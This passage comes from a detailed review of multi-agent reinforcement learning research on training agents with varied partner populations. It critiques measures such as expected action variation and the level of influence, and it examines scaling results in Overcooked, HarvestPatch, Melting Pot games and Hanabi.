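3. For each pair of agents in a population, compare these frequencies state by state. The distance between two agents in one state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their frequencies.
4. Average the distances over all the states and then over all the pairs.

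Suppose a population has two cooks and the pool has three states. In the first state, both cooks always go left, so their distance is 0. In the second, one always goes left and the other always goes right, so it is 1. In the third, one cook goes left half the time and right half the time, while the other goes left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent. The distance is then half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. The population's expected action variation is the average of 0, 1 and 0.3, which is 0.43. (The published pseudocode leaves out the halving, but the stated range of 0 to 1 requires it.)

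The researchers describe the result as the probability that two randomly chosen members act differently in the same state. This is exact if each agent always takes the same action in a given state, but only approximate if agents act partly at random. For example, two agents that each choose left or right with equal probability will differ half the time, yet the distance between them is 0 because their action probabilities are identical.

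| Game | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.54 | – |
| HarvestPatch | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | – |
| Capture the Flag | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | – |

Variation rose with N in all four games, although nothing in the training rewarded agents for being different. It is zero at N = 1 by definition, because there is only one policy. The measure averages over pairs of different agents, so its rise from N = 2 to N = 8 means that the average pair differed more in the larger population. McKee and colleagues attribute the variation to random starting networks and independent exploration, but a population of two has both of these. Another likely reason for the rise is that two agents that constantly play together adapt to each other more closely than two members of a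 group of eight.

The researchers also checked the measure on populations they had deliberately made more varied. In HarvestPatch, they trained groups of four whose members had different degrees of social value orientation, a built-in preference for how the players should share the rewards. This raised expected action variation from 0.30 to 0.37, while giving all four members the same preference left it at 0.30.

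The measure compares actions, not outcomes, and McKee and colleagues point out that different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome. For example, two cooks who walk round opposite sides of an empty counter count as different even if they arrive together. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a similar average over pairs of agents for continuous actions, such as steering angles. Its distance also reflects how far apart the actions are, so two nearly equal angles count as nearly the same, but it doesn't compare outcomes either.

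### Performance with other populations

| Population size (N) | HarvestPatch (reward) | Traffic Navigation (reward) | Overcooked (reward) | Capture the Flag (Elo rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1,042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1,123 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 1,145 |

The researchers used an analysis of variance for the three games with rewards. Its F statistic compares differences between population sizes with differences between runs of the same size, and averages about 1 if N has no effect. They found no effect of N in HarvestPatch (F(3,16) = 0.06, p = 1.0) or Traffic Navigation (F(3,16) = 0.22, p = 1.0). In Overcooked the effect was clear (F(3,76) = 5.2, p = 0.0077), and agents from populations of eight scored 52 per cent more than self-play agents.

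About 62 per cent of the Overcooked gain came with the second agent, but the step from N = 1 to N = 2 was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and neither were the differences between populations of two, four and eight. Only the populations of four and eight clearly beat self-play. The data are therefore better evidence that there was a gain than that most of it came from the second agent. *PopGen* (2026), which builds its training populations differently, gives some support for diminishing returns in Overcooked, as average reward with held-out partners levelled off beyond four policies.

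The Capture the Flag ratings use the Elo system from chess. The researchers played 100 matches between every two populations and adjusted the ratings until they fitted the results. If one population's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score per match is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 185-point difference between N = 2 and N = 1 gives the population of two an expected score of 74 per cent against self-play agents, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Populations of four should score 65 per cent against populations of two, and populations of eight 61 per cent against populations of four. The next doubling adds only 22 points, so a population of 16 should score 53 per cent against a population of eight.

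These ratings measure strength only relative to the other populations in the experiment, which all used the same learning algorithm. An opponent with an unfamiliar style might beat all of them, or do much better against the population of 8 than against the population of 16. A single rating also cannot represent cycles, since rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating. The small gain from 8 to 16 therefore does not rule out a larger gain beyond 16, for the reasons Czarnecki and colleagues gave.

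### How much the null results rule out

Five runs per population size are few, and rewards varied a good deal from run to run, partly because some maps contain more apples than others. The published averages and spreads give a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change from N = 1 to N = 8:

| Game | Measured change | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | −4% | −27% to +19% |
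| Traffic Navigation | +4% | −11% to +18% |
| Overcooked | +52% | +24% to +79% |

A gain as large as the one in Overcooked is thus very unlikely in the other two games, but a gain of 10 or 15 per cent is quite possible. Even the Overcooked gain would not have been significant with only five runs, because the same averages and spreads would have given an F of about 1.3, and significance at the 5 per cent level requires 3.24.

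The researchers trained every population size on the same five maps, so they could have made the test more sensitive, without any more training, by comparing population sizes within each map. This would have removed the differences between maps. Their analysis has 16 degrees of freedom, which shows that it treated all 20 runs as independent.

### Training on more levels

In a companion experiment, McKee and colleagues kept N at 1 and varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000. They compared each agent's reward on its training levels with its reward on 100 new ones. The table gives the difference in points, averaged over ten runs (nine in Capture the Flag).

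| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 359.2 | 210.6 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 30.3 | 342.8 | 177.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 248.8 | 45.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 11.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 11.2 |

The researchers conclude that the gap comes close to zero at about 1,000 levels. This is roughly true of three of the games, but in Overcooked the gap at 1,000 levels was still about a sixth of the training score. Overcooked agents trained in a single kitchen averaged 360 points in that kitchen and 0.4 in new ones.

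Training on more levels sometimes made agents worse on levels they had already trained on. In Capture the Flag, the Elo rating on the one level shared by all the agents' training sets peaked at 1,245 for agents trained on 100 levels and was 1,124 for those trained on 10,000. On new levels, the rating kept rising, from 258 with one training level to 1,369 with 10,000. Agents trained only on the shared level had the lowest rating even on that level, at 604. McKee and colleagues suggest that capturing flags is hard to learn on a single large map, where rewards are rare. A wider set of levels gives the agent some easier maps to start on.

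The agents in the levels experiment all trained in self-play, and the large populations each trained on a single level. The results therefore do not show whether extra partners still help an agent that has practised in 1,000 kitchens, or whether population training helps at all in an unfamiliar kitchen. Training with many partners and training on many levels may partly substitute for each other, since Jha and colleagues later found that practice on many levels with the same partner can improve play with new partners. Zhang and colleagues have since combined varied partners with varied levels in Overcooked.

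### Why more variety did not always help

Expected action variation rose in all four games, but performance rose in only two, so more variation does not guarantee a noticeable gain. In HarvestPatch, the clearest case, populations of eight had more variation than those in Capture the Flag (0.49 against 0.44) but performed no better than self-play.

The two successes do not prove that variety caused the gains either, because raising N also meant that agents met their own copies less often and that the population received more training in total. Separating these effects would require comparing populations of the same size with different amounts of variety.

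Larger training populations probably could not have raised scores much in Traffic Navigation. Self-play agents scored 65.5 with their own copies on their one training level in the levels experiment, and 56.8 with other populations in the population experiment, which is 13 per cent less. The corresponding scores in Overcooked were 359.7 and 199.5, a drop of 45 per cent. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different sets of runs, but it fits the coverage model's prediction that added partners help most where a mismatch between partners lowers scores most.

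Another possible explanation is that members that learn together drift towards one convention, so all eight may drive on the same side of the road. The low variation in Traffic Navigation (0.18 at N = 8) is consistent with this. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that training against a mixture of policies makes an agent more robust but does not solve incompatible conventions. They instead showed the agent a few examples of how the group it would join behaved, and 20 observations were enough for it to learn which side to drive on. Still, if agents from different populations had regularly met head-on in McKee and colleagues' version, reward would probably have dropped by more than 13 per cent. Irregular walls and a smaller collision penalty may have made such a convention less important.

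Neither explanation works well for HarvestPatch. Weak interaction cannot explain the null result, because players affect one another a great deal: anyone who strips a patch takes away everyone's future apples. The levels experiment showed this directly. An agent trained on one level earned the most when the other five players had trained on 10,000 levels, and an agent trained on 10,000 levels earned the least when the other five had trained on one.

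A better interpretation is that the other players changed how much an agent could earn without much changing what it should do. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied Harvest, an earlier version of the game, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They define an intertemporal social dilemma as one in which selfish play gives the highest reward over a short enough period, whatever the other players do. If fast picking is the best response to nearly everyone, an agent can learn it by playing with copies of itself, and training with more co-players would not help.

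The regrowth rules suggest, however, that the best response can depend on the co-players. If a patch has one apple left and 20 bare spots, the next apple will take about 50 steps to appear on average, but once three apples are standing, the patch will produce nearly one every two steps. An agent whose neighbours spare the last apple does much better in the long run if it spares it too, while an agent with a greedy neighbour should eat it at once. An agent can learn this from its training population only if some members show restraint.

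There were probably few such members. In McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, populations of 30 selfish agents could not consistently avoid exhausting the apples in a five-player version of HarvestPatch. Agents like these may all pick as fast as they can but differ in which patch they visit and which route they take, which raises expected action variation. This is an interpretation, because nobody trained a separate best response to each co-player in these experiments and checked whether the responses differed.

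The distinction matters for predicting where a larger population will help. *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the level of influence, which measures how much an agent's reward depends on which co-player it meets. This measure could be high in HarvestPatch even if the same greedy policy were the best response to every co-player.

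## Measuring how much players affect each other, and what it predicts

Larger training populations take more compute, so it would help to know in advance where they are worth using. Chen and colleagues argue that varied co-players are most useful where players interact strongly, and they illustrate this with driving. A self-driving car gains much more from practice with different kinds of driver at a roundabout, where each car's path depends on the others, than on a motorway, where cars mostly keep to their lanes and other drivers' habits matter little. The level of influence is their attempt to measure how strongly players interact. They first posted the work as *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023).

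### What the level of influence measures

Chen and colleagues call the focal agent Alice and the co-player Bob. They define the level of influence as I(R; ϑ | φ), where:

- R is the total reward Alice collects in a game
- ϑ is Bob's policy, drawn at random from a set of policies
- φ is Alice's policy, also drawn from a set

The letter I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means that Alice's policy stays fixed while Bob's varies. Written out, the definition is:

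I(R; ϑ | φ) = Σ P(φ) Σ P(ϑ) KL( P(R | ϑ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ) )

The first sum runs over Alice's policies and the second over Bob's. P(R | ϑ, φ) is the distribution of Alice's reward with one particular Bob, and P(R | φ) is the distribution with a Bob picked at random. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Parekh and Losey's bound, is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose there are two equally likely Bobs. If Alice always earns 1 point with both, she can't tell from her reward which Bob she met, and the level of influence is 0 bits. If she always earns 0 with one and 1 with the other, the reward she gets has a probability of 1/2 before she knows which Bob she has met and 1 afterwards. The divergence is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 for each Bob, so the level of influence is 1 bit. If she earns the point three quarters of the time with one Bob and a quarter of the time with the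 other, the level of influence is 0.19 bits.

The level of influence does not depend on how far apart the rewards are. If Alice always earns 0 points with one Bob and 100 with another, the level of influence is 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit if she always earns 99 with the first and 100 with the second. It therefore measures how reliably Alice's reward identifies which Bob she played with, not how much reward she stands to lose with the wrong one.

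### Estimating it from self-play

Nobody can list every policy Bob might follow, so Chen and colleagues use checkpoints from self-play:

1. Train six agents separately for 5 million steps each. One provides the Alices and the other five provide the Bobs.
2. Take four late checkpoints of Alice, and nine checkpoints of each Bob, from 200,000 steps to the end of training.
3. Play six games between each Alice and each Bob, and sort Alice's rewards into a histogram.
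4. For each Alice checkpoint and each Bob training run, calculate the mutual information between Alice's reward and which of the nine checkpoints she met. Average the 20 results.

The fourth step compares only checkpoints from the same training run, so the estimate mostly reflects how Alice's reward changes as Bob gets better at the game. Suppose one Bob in the four-option naming game learned early to name the first option, and another learned to name the second. Alice might score 1 with every checkpoint of the first Bob and 0 with every checkpoint of the second. The estimate would be 0 for each run and 0 on average, even though Alice's reward depends entirely on which Bob she plays with.

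Playing only a few games per pair also inflates the estimate. In an extreme case, suppose Alice plays one game with each of two Bobs who have no effect on her reward, and happens to earn 3 points in one and 7 in the other. In the histogram, her reward would appear to identify Bob perfectly, giving an estimate of 1 bit. With nine checkpoints, six games each and five histogram bins, the inflation is roughly 0.4 bits by the usual approximation. Chen and colleagues' estimates, which they report without a unit, range from 0.98 to 1.44. A value near 1 therefore means little by itself, but differences between maps can still be informative if the inflation is similar on each.

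### Four games on four maps

The experiment used two-player games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent test environments. The players walk around a grid, pick up two kinds of resource and fire beams at each other. Neither can see what the other is carrying. A hit triggers a small payoff game, in which each player's resources determine its strategy. For example, a player holding three of the first resource and one of the second plays the first strategy with a weight of 75 per cent and the second with 25 per cent. Both players return to the map five steps later. A game lasts 2,000 steps, so they can meet many times.

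The four games differ only in their payoffs. The table shows what a player earns for each combination of pure strategies.

| Own strategy | Other player's strategy | Chicken | Pure Coordination | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| First | Second | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | First | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each game had four maps: Small (6 × 6 squares), Medium (7 × 8), Large (9 × 13) and Obstacle (also 9 × 13). On every map, Chen and colleagues trained five self-play agents, one population of three and one population of five. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. Agents in a population played only with its other members, so each met two or four different co-players.

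The researchers then paired every agent with four held-out partners for ten games each. All four were checkpoints from another self-play run, saved at 1.4, 2.6, 3.8 and 5 million steps.

### How well it predicted the gains

Chen and colleagues define the "average improvement" in the table as the average of two gains in reward: from one policy (self-play) to three, and from three to five. The score for three policies cancels out, so the measure equals half the rise in reward from self-play to a population of five.

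| Game | Map | Level of influence | Average improvement (points) | Total gain, N = 1 to N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Small | 1.291 | 1.41 | 3.9% |
| Chicken | Medium | 1.364 | 3.83 | 9.1% |
| Chicken | Large | 1.438 | 4.93 | 15.3% |
| Chicken | Obstacle | 1.227 | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Pure Coordination | Small | 1.117 | 1.80 | 18.1% |
| Pure Coordination | Medium | 1.071 | 1.02 | 8.1% |
| Pure Coordination | Large | 0.976 | 0.91 | 8.3% |
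| Pure Coordination | Obstacle | 0.976 | 0.30 | 3.2% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Small | 1.377 | 7.05 | 24.8% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Medium | 1.385 | 9.47 | 29.3% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Large | 1.180 | 3.79 | 12.2% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Obstacle | 1.100 | 3.24 | 14.4% |
| Stag Hunt | Small | 1.397 | 5.17 | 16.3% |
| Stag Hunt | Medium | 1.431 | 8.10 | 23.7% |
| Stag Hunt | Large | 1.424 | 5.23 | 17.1% |
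| Stag Hunt | Obstacle | 1.063 | 1.95 | 8.2% |

In every game, the map with the highest influence also had the largest improvement. Map size alone would not have predicted this, because that map was Large in Chicken and Small in Pure Coordination.

The correlation between the level of influence and the average improvement was 0.99 in Chicken, 0.86 in Pure Coordination, 0.94 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.87 in Stag Hunt. Each correlation is based on only four maps. With four points, the two-sided p-value under the usual normal model is 1 − |r|, which gives about 0.01, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. Only the Chicken result would be significant at the conventional 5 per cent level.

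Together, the four results are stronger evidence. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.004, but it assumes independent tests, and these are not fully independent because all four games use the same maps. Self-play agents scored lowest on Obstacle in every game, perhaps because players met less often there. Fewer meetings could reduce both the level of influence and the benefit of training with more co-players. Chen and colleagues left Obstacle out of a shorter version of the paper, and the average correlation over the other three maps was 0.85. With three points, unrelated quantities would correlate at least that strongly about a third of the time. In Stag Hunt, removing Obstacle reduces the correlation from 0.87 to 0.67.

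The correlations remain high when improvement is measured as a percentage instead of in points (1.00, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.88). However, Chen and colleagues warn against comparisons across games. The Prisoner's Dilemma on Obstacle had a lower level of influence than Chicken on Small (1.100 against 1.291) but more than twice the improvement in points. Multiplying all of a game's payoffs by ten would multiply the improvement by ten without changing the mutual information. Researchers can therefore use the measure to rank maps within one game, but not to determine whether Overcooked needs a larger population than Capture the Flag.

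### What the gains themselves show

The evidence that larger populations helped at all is also weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues report a significant effect of population size in all 16 cases, with p-values as low as 10⁻⁵⁶. Their F statistics and p-values imply about 180 observations per test, but each map had only seven independent training runs, with five in self-play and one for each larger population. The tests therefore show that these particular agents scored differently, but are much weaker evidence that another population of five would also beat self-play.

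Using test partners from a single run adds to the problem. In Pure Coordination, players score by carrying the same resource. If the test run had settled on red, a population that also happened to settle on red would do well with all four checkpoints without having learned to adapt to anyone. Checkpoints from several runs would have made a coincidence like this less likely.

Finally, as in McKee and colleagues' experiment, larger populations received more training in total. A population of five trained for 50 million steps, while a self-play agent trained for 10 million. With 50 million steps, a developer could instead train one self-play agent for longer, or train five and keep the one that does best with a separate set of partners. The experiment did not include either option.

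### Sharing out a training budget

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the level of influence could guide how training steps are divided among maps. They gave each game a total of 120 million steps across its four maps. An even split is enough to train a population of three on every map.

Their alternative first averages the level of influence across the four maps. A map more than one standard deviation above the average gets 50 million steps, enough for a population of five. A map more than one standard deviation below gets 10 million, enough for one self-play agent. The others get 30 million, with adjustments to keep the total at 120 million. In every game, the map with the most influence got a population of five and Obstacle got a single agent.

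The choice of top map was sometimes nearly arbitrary. In Stag Hunt, the estimate for Medium was only 0.007 higher than the one for Large, and the estimates had standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.07.

The researchers divided each agent's score by the self-play score on the same map and averaged the results. They report that allocation by influence beat the even split in Chicken (one-tailed p = 0.0001), Pure Coordination (p = 0.0000001) and Stag Hunt (p = 0.004). The difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma was not significant (p = 0.22).

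However, this advantage does not appear when the published scores for each map are averaged with equal weight on all four maps. The table shows averages calculated from those scores, where 1 is the self-play level.

| Game | Even split | By influence, each map counted equally | By influence, each policy counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1.078 | 1.070 | 1.095 |
| Pure Coordination | 1.055 | 1.074 | 1.104 |
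| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.187 | 1.161 | 1.210 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.120 | 1.121 | 1.161 |

When each map counts equally, allocation by influence clearly wins only in Pure Coordination, roughly ties in Stag Hunt and loses in the other two. When each policy counts equally, it wins in all four, because the map with five policies then counts five times as much as Obstacle, which has one. Chen and colleagues say their averages cover all populations across the four maps, so weighting by policy may explain their result, but they may also have trained new agents for the comparison. Equal weight on each map seems fairer if the aim is a good agent for every map.

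The allocation rule also depends on a prediction that the correlations did not test. The level of influence correlated with the gain from one policy to five, but moving resources between maps helps only if going from three policies to five on one map gains more than going from three to one loses on another. In Chicken, the normalised score rose by 0.045 on Large and fell by 0.080 on Obstacle.

Chen and colleagues report that estimating the level of influence takes 30 million extra steps, or 25 per cent of the budget, for six agents trained for 5 million steps each. Using one Bob run instead of five reduces this to 10 million steps. They found that this made the estimates noisier but did not noticeably weaken the allocation. Both step counts appear to cover only one map. If each of the four maps needs its own self-play agents, the full version takes 120 million extra steps and the reduced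 version takes 40 million. Some of those agents could perhaps join the training populations, which would offset part of the extra training.

### A different reward does not mean a different best response

If co-players affect the focal agent's reward but not which actions are best for it, the focal agent learns nothing from training with more of them. This may have happened in HarvestPatch. The level of influence can still be high in such a game.

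Consider three small games in which Alice chooses A or B and meets one of two equally likely Bobs. The numbers are her rewards.

| Game | Alice's action | With the first Bob | With the second Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | A | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 10 |

If Alice trains only with the first Bob, she learns to play A in all three games. In Game 1, her reward falls from 10 to 1 when she meets the second Bob, so the level of influence is 1 bit. But A is still her best choice, and training with the second Bob would not have helped.

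In Game 2, she earns the same rewards by playing A, so the level of influence is again 1 bit. This time, training with both Bobs could raise her reward with the second Bob from 1 to 10, if she can tell them apart. In Game 3, she always earns 5, so the level of influence is 0. She could still double her reward with the second Bob by switching to B if she recognised him, although Chen and colleagues suggest that varied training has little value when the level of influence is 0.

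The calculation can't predict the value of another training partner because it holds Alice's policy fixed and uses only the rewards she earns with it. That value depends on what she could earn by acting differently. If β₁ and β₂ are her best responses to Bob 1 and Bob 2, and S is her expected score, the relevant quantity is S(β₂, Bob 2) − S(β₁, Bob 2), which equals 0 in Game 1, 9 in Game 2 and 5 in Game 3. This is the regret that Villin and colleagues use to weight training partners, applied to an agent that has trained with only one Bob.

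Game theorists have long separated the two kinds of effect. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) splits any finite game into three parts, one of which is called nonstrategic. The nonstrategic part adds an amount to each player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. It can raise or lower everyone's payoffs, but it leaves best responses and equilibria unchanged. *Decomposition of games* (2019) defines a purely nonstrategic game in the same way. In Game 1, for example, replacing the first Bob with the second just subtracts 9 points from each of Alice's options.

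The same calculation works for the payoffs in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The nonstrategic part is a player's payoff averaged over their own two strategies. In Pure Coordination, this average is 0.5 whichever strategy the other player uses, so the other player matters only by changing which strategy is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this average is 4 if the other player uses the first strategy and 0.5 if they use the second. Most of the other player's effect is therefore nonstrategic, and the second strategy is always the better reply.

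The Prisoner's Dilemma had the largest average percentage gain of the four games, though higher scores need not mean more cooperation. If the game were a single encounter, agents would have nothing to learn from varied co-players. The gain most likely arose because players in the full game also have to find each other, decide how long to collect resources and meet repeatedly, so one player's behaviour can affect how the other should play later. A payoff table alone is therefore not enough to rule out a benefit from more training partners.

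Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, turn the distinction into a rule for counting partners. They group all possible partners by best response. A minimum coverage set includes a best response to every partner, and removing any policy from it would leave some partner without one. The set contains only A in Game 1, but both A and B in Games 2 and 3. In principle, an agent needs only one suitable training partner for each policy in the set, provided that it can work out which response its current partner calls for. Adding more partners who call for the same response does not help. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) makes the related point that many different policies of one agent can have the same influence on another.

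### Later measures of interaction

Later experiments suggest that it matters whether an agent can use differences between its partners. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked with partners that were fast or slow at preparing ingredients and at serving soup. The focal agent could use an extra action to tell its partner which job to do. A comparison agent trained with the same range of partners but could not direct them.

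The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the partner's speed at each job from the focal agent's memory. The classifiers did much worse with the agent that could not give directions. Its memory contained even less information about partners than the memory of an agent that could give directions but had trained with only one partner. A slow partner can reduce the number of soups whether or not the agent can give directions, but an agent that cannot reassign jobs has less reason to keep track of who is slow. This supports the distinction between affecting the reward and affecting the best response, although the classifiers measured what the agents remembered, not how much they gained from a larger population.

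"Influence" in that experiment also runs in the opposite direction, from the focal agent to its partner. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses this kind of influence as a training reward when building a pool of teams. An agent earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to take the action expected to change the kitchen most, which the paper treats as a sign of a useful next step. Because influence need not help with the task, a later stage of training steers agents towards the teams in the pool that scored well.

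*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measures how much players rely on each other's actions to reach a shared goal, without using reward. In Overcooked, for instance, one cook might plate a soup that the other has cooked. Leading agents consistently showed little interdependence when paired with people and with models of people. Teams with higher rewards were not necessarily more interdependent, since two cooks can fill orders while barely interacting.

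The closest replacement for the level of influence is a table of scores between partners and best responses. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, includes such a table for its test partners. For most of these partners, the library trains a separate agent with each one, then tests every trained agent with every partner. If the agent trained for one partner does just as well with another, the two partners do not need different best responses. The table would distinguish Games 1 and 2, which have the same level of influence. The library checks separately whether partners behave differently.

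*ROTATE* (2025) uses a similar comparison to choose test partners. It drops candidates whose scores with their intended teammates are close to their scores with others, on the grounds that they add no diversity. Both works use these tables to assess sets of test partners, so it remains open whether the tables would predict the gain from a larger training population better than the level of influence does. The tables also take a lot of compute. A table for 30 partners requires 30 training runs and 900 pairings, which may take more compute than training with all 30.

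## How far the gains go as partners are added

No measure yet reliably predicts how much a larger training population will help in a given game, so researchers mostly add partners and test the agent each time. The resulting curves are hard to compare across studies. Adding partners leaves less practice with each one if total practice is fixed, and gives the agent more training data overall if practice per partner is fixed. The test partners also vary, from a single agent that imitates a person to a panel of 40 agents.

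### Up to 128 partners in Overcooked

Strouse and colleagues chose a population size of 32 for Fictitious Co-Play after trying six sizes. They tested each agent with a human proxy in five kitchens and counted the soups the pair delivered in 540 steps. The average was 8.4 soups with a population of 4, 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. It hardly changed beyond that, at 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128.

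The final agent always trained for a billion steps, so a larger N meant fewer steps with each partner. Each partner also needed a billion steps of its own training, so total training rose from 5 billion steps for N = 4 to 129 billion for N = 128. Each additional partner added about 0.15 soups between N = 4 and N = 16, and 0.025 between N = 16 and N = 32.

The researchers place the plateau at about 32 partners, but it may begin earlier. Each score averages five training runs, and the difference between the scores at 16 and 32 partners is small enough to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). The coverage model with ten equally common conventions gives nearly the same curve (8.4, 9.2, 10.1, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.7), although a model with three adjustable parameters can easily fit six points.

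Training with all three checkpoints from each run helped the agent more than increasing the number of runs from four to 32. The agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with the twelve policies from four runs, but 4.7 after training with only the finished partners from 32 runs. The mix of skill levels probably helped because the human proxy doesn't play like an expert. The plateau at 32 runs was measured with only this one test partner, and partners with rarer habits might reveal further gains.

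### Five-player Hanabi

In Hanabi, the players build five stacks of cards together, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for every card they place, up to 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a few hint tokens to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. A third wrong play ends the game.

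There are too few hints to describe every card, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. Agents that train together might learn to treat a hint about red as an instruction to play the newest card, while another team might use the same hint to mean that the newest card is safe to discard. A newcomer that misreads the hint discards a card the team needs or plays the wrong one, and in a five-player game it has to interpret hints from four others.

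Population training also needs a lot of memory in this game. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a limit of 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. Within that limit, they could train only one partner with either TrajeDi or MEP, two older methods that reward partners for behaving differently, because each partner needs its own store of past games.

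An alternative, Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), puts the whole population in one network. All the partners share the layers that process the cards and store information about the game so far. Each partner's only separate part is a small two-layer module that chooses its actions, so adding a partner means adding one module.

Partners that share most of a network can easily end up identical. ScaPT therefore tries to increase I(A; U | H), the mutual information between the action A and the index U of the module that chose it, given the partner's observation history H. In practice, when one module chooses an action, training lowers the other modules' value estimates for that action in the same position. Without this step, the modules in two-player Hanabi soon chose the same action nearly every time. Training scores stayed high, but the main agent did badly with new partners.

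Hui and colleagues also built TrajeDi and MEP into the shared network, which let them train all three methods with 2, 5, 8 and 15 partners. They tested the resulting agents with 40 agents from four ordinary self-play methods. ScaPT's score nearly doubled between two partners and five, from 6.18 to 11.35. It was 11.39 with eight partners and fell to 9.10 with 15. MEP went from 7.08 to 8.84, 10.48 and 8.25, and TrajeDi from 3.71 to 8.38, 9.86 and 9.01. (The paper's text reports smaller gains between two and five partners, but those figures are for teams made up of agents from the same method.)

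For ScaPT and TrajeDi, the gain from increasing the number of partners from two to five is much larger than the variation between training runs. The drop in score at 15 partners is less certain. Each score averages four runs, and if the published spreads are standard deviations, the drop has a p-value of about 0.11 for ScaPT, 0.06 for MEP and 0.5 for TrajeDi. However, the score of MEP-trained agents playing with each other also fell from 10.98 to 6.78, which is too large a drop to be due to chance.

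Having less data on each partner could explain this. Every agent trained for 500 epochs on batches of 128 examples, whatever the population size. If the partners appeared equally often, an average batch held 64 examples per partner with two partners, but fewer than nine with 15. An agent with 15 partners may therefore not have finished learning.

The shared network may also have lowered the scores, since 15 small modules on top of the same layers may be unable to play both differently and well. ScaPT's penalty also has one term for each of the other modules, so going from two modules to 15 raises the number of terms from one to 14. Unless the researchers reduced the penalty's weight, it would have grown accordingly. In a separate test, too large a weight made the partners play worse without making them more varied. A larger penalty can't fully explain the drop, though, because MEP and TrajeDi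 promote variety in other ways and their scores fell too. The shared network also didn't hurt MEP in two-player Hanabi, where MEP scored about as well as it did with separate networks.

Hui and colleagues conclude that each method has its own best population size and that the question needs more research. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Training the 15-partner agents for longer would test the first, and giving the 15 partners separate networks would test the second.

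What the results do show is how much a cheap way of adding partners can be worth. Ordinary MEP with its single partner scored 6.69 with the outside agents. In the shared network with eight partners, the same method scored 10.48, which is most of the way to ScaPT's 11.39. (The published spreads for MEP with one partner and with two are identical, so one set may be a copying error.)

Even the best of these scores is less than half the maximum. In the easier two-player game, agents trained with five partners scored between 14.1 and 16.0 with the outside agents, compared with 7.7 for self-play. This is more encouraging than the result Hu and colleagues got from their early population in Hanabi. But their colour-shuffling method, which needs no population, scored 13.5 in the same test.

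### Matching games with up to 100 options

Hui and colleagues also used much simpler games, in which one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column at the same time, and both receive the number in the cell where the two meet. They increased the tables from 10 rows and columns to 100 to test whether harder games need more partners.

On a matrix with 50 rows and columns and with a population of two, every method did well in self-play and much worse in cross-play. As the population grew, ScaPT's cross-play score recovered markedly, but the scores of TrajeDi and MEP did not.

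The agent makes only one choice and cannot recognise its partner, so it can improve its cross-play score only by choosing options that suit more of the possible partners. The tables consist of 10 × 10 blocks, and each block has one such option, a column that gives the full reward against two different rows. Every other column does so against one row at most. Training with many different partners gives an agent a reason to prefer the two-row column, but training with only two probably does not.

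The failure of the older methods shows that adding partners is not enough on its own. The added partners also have to differ in ways that matter for the agent's choice, and the training method has to use those differences.

### Partners written by a language model

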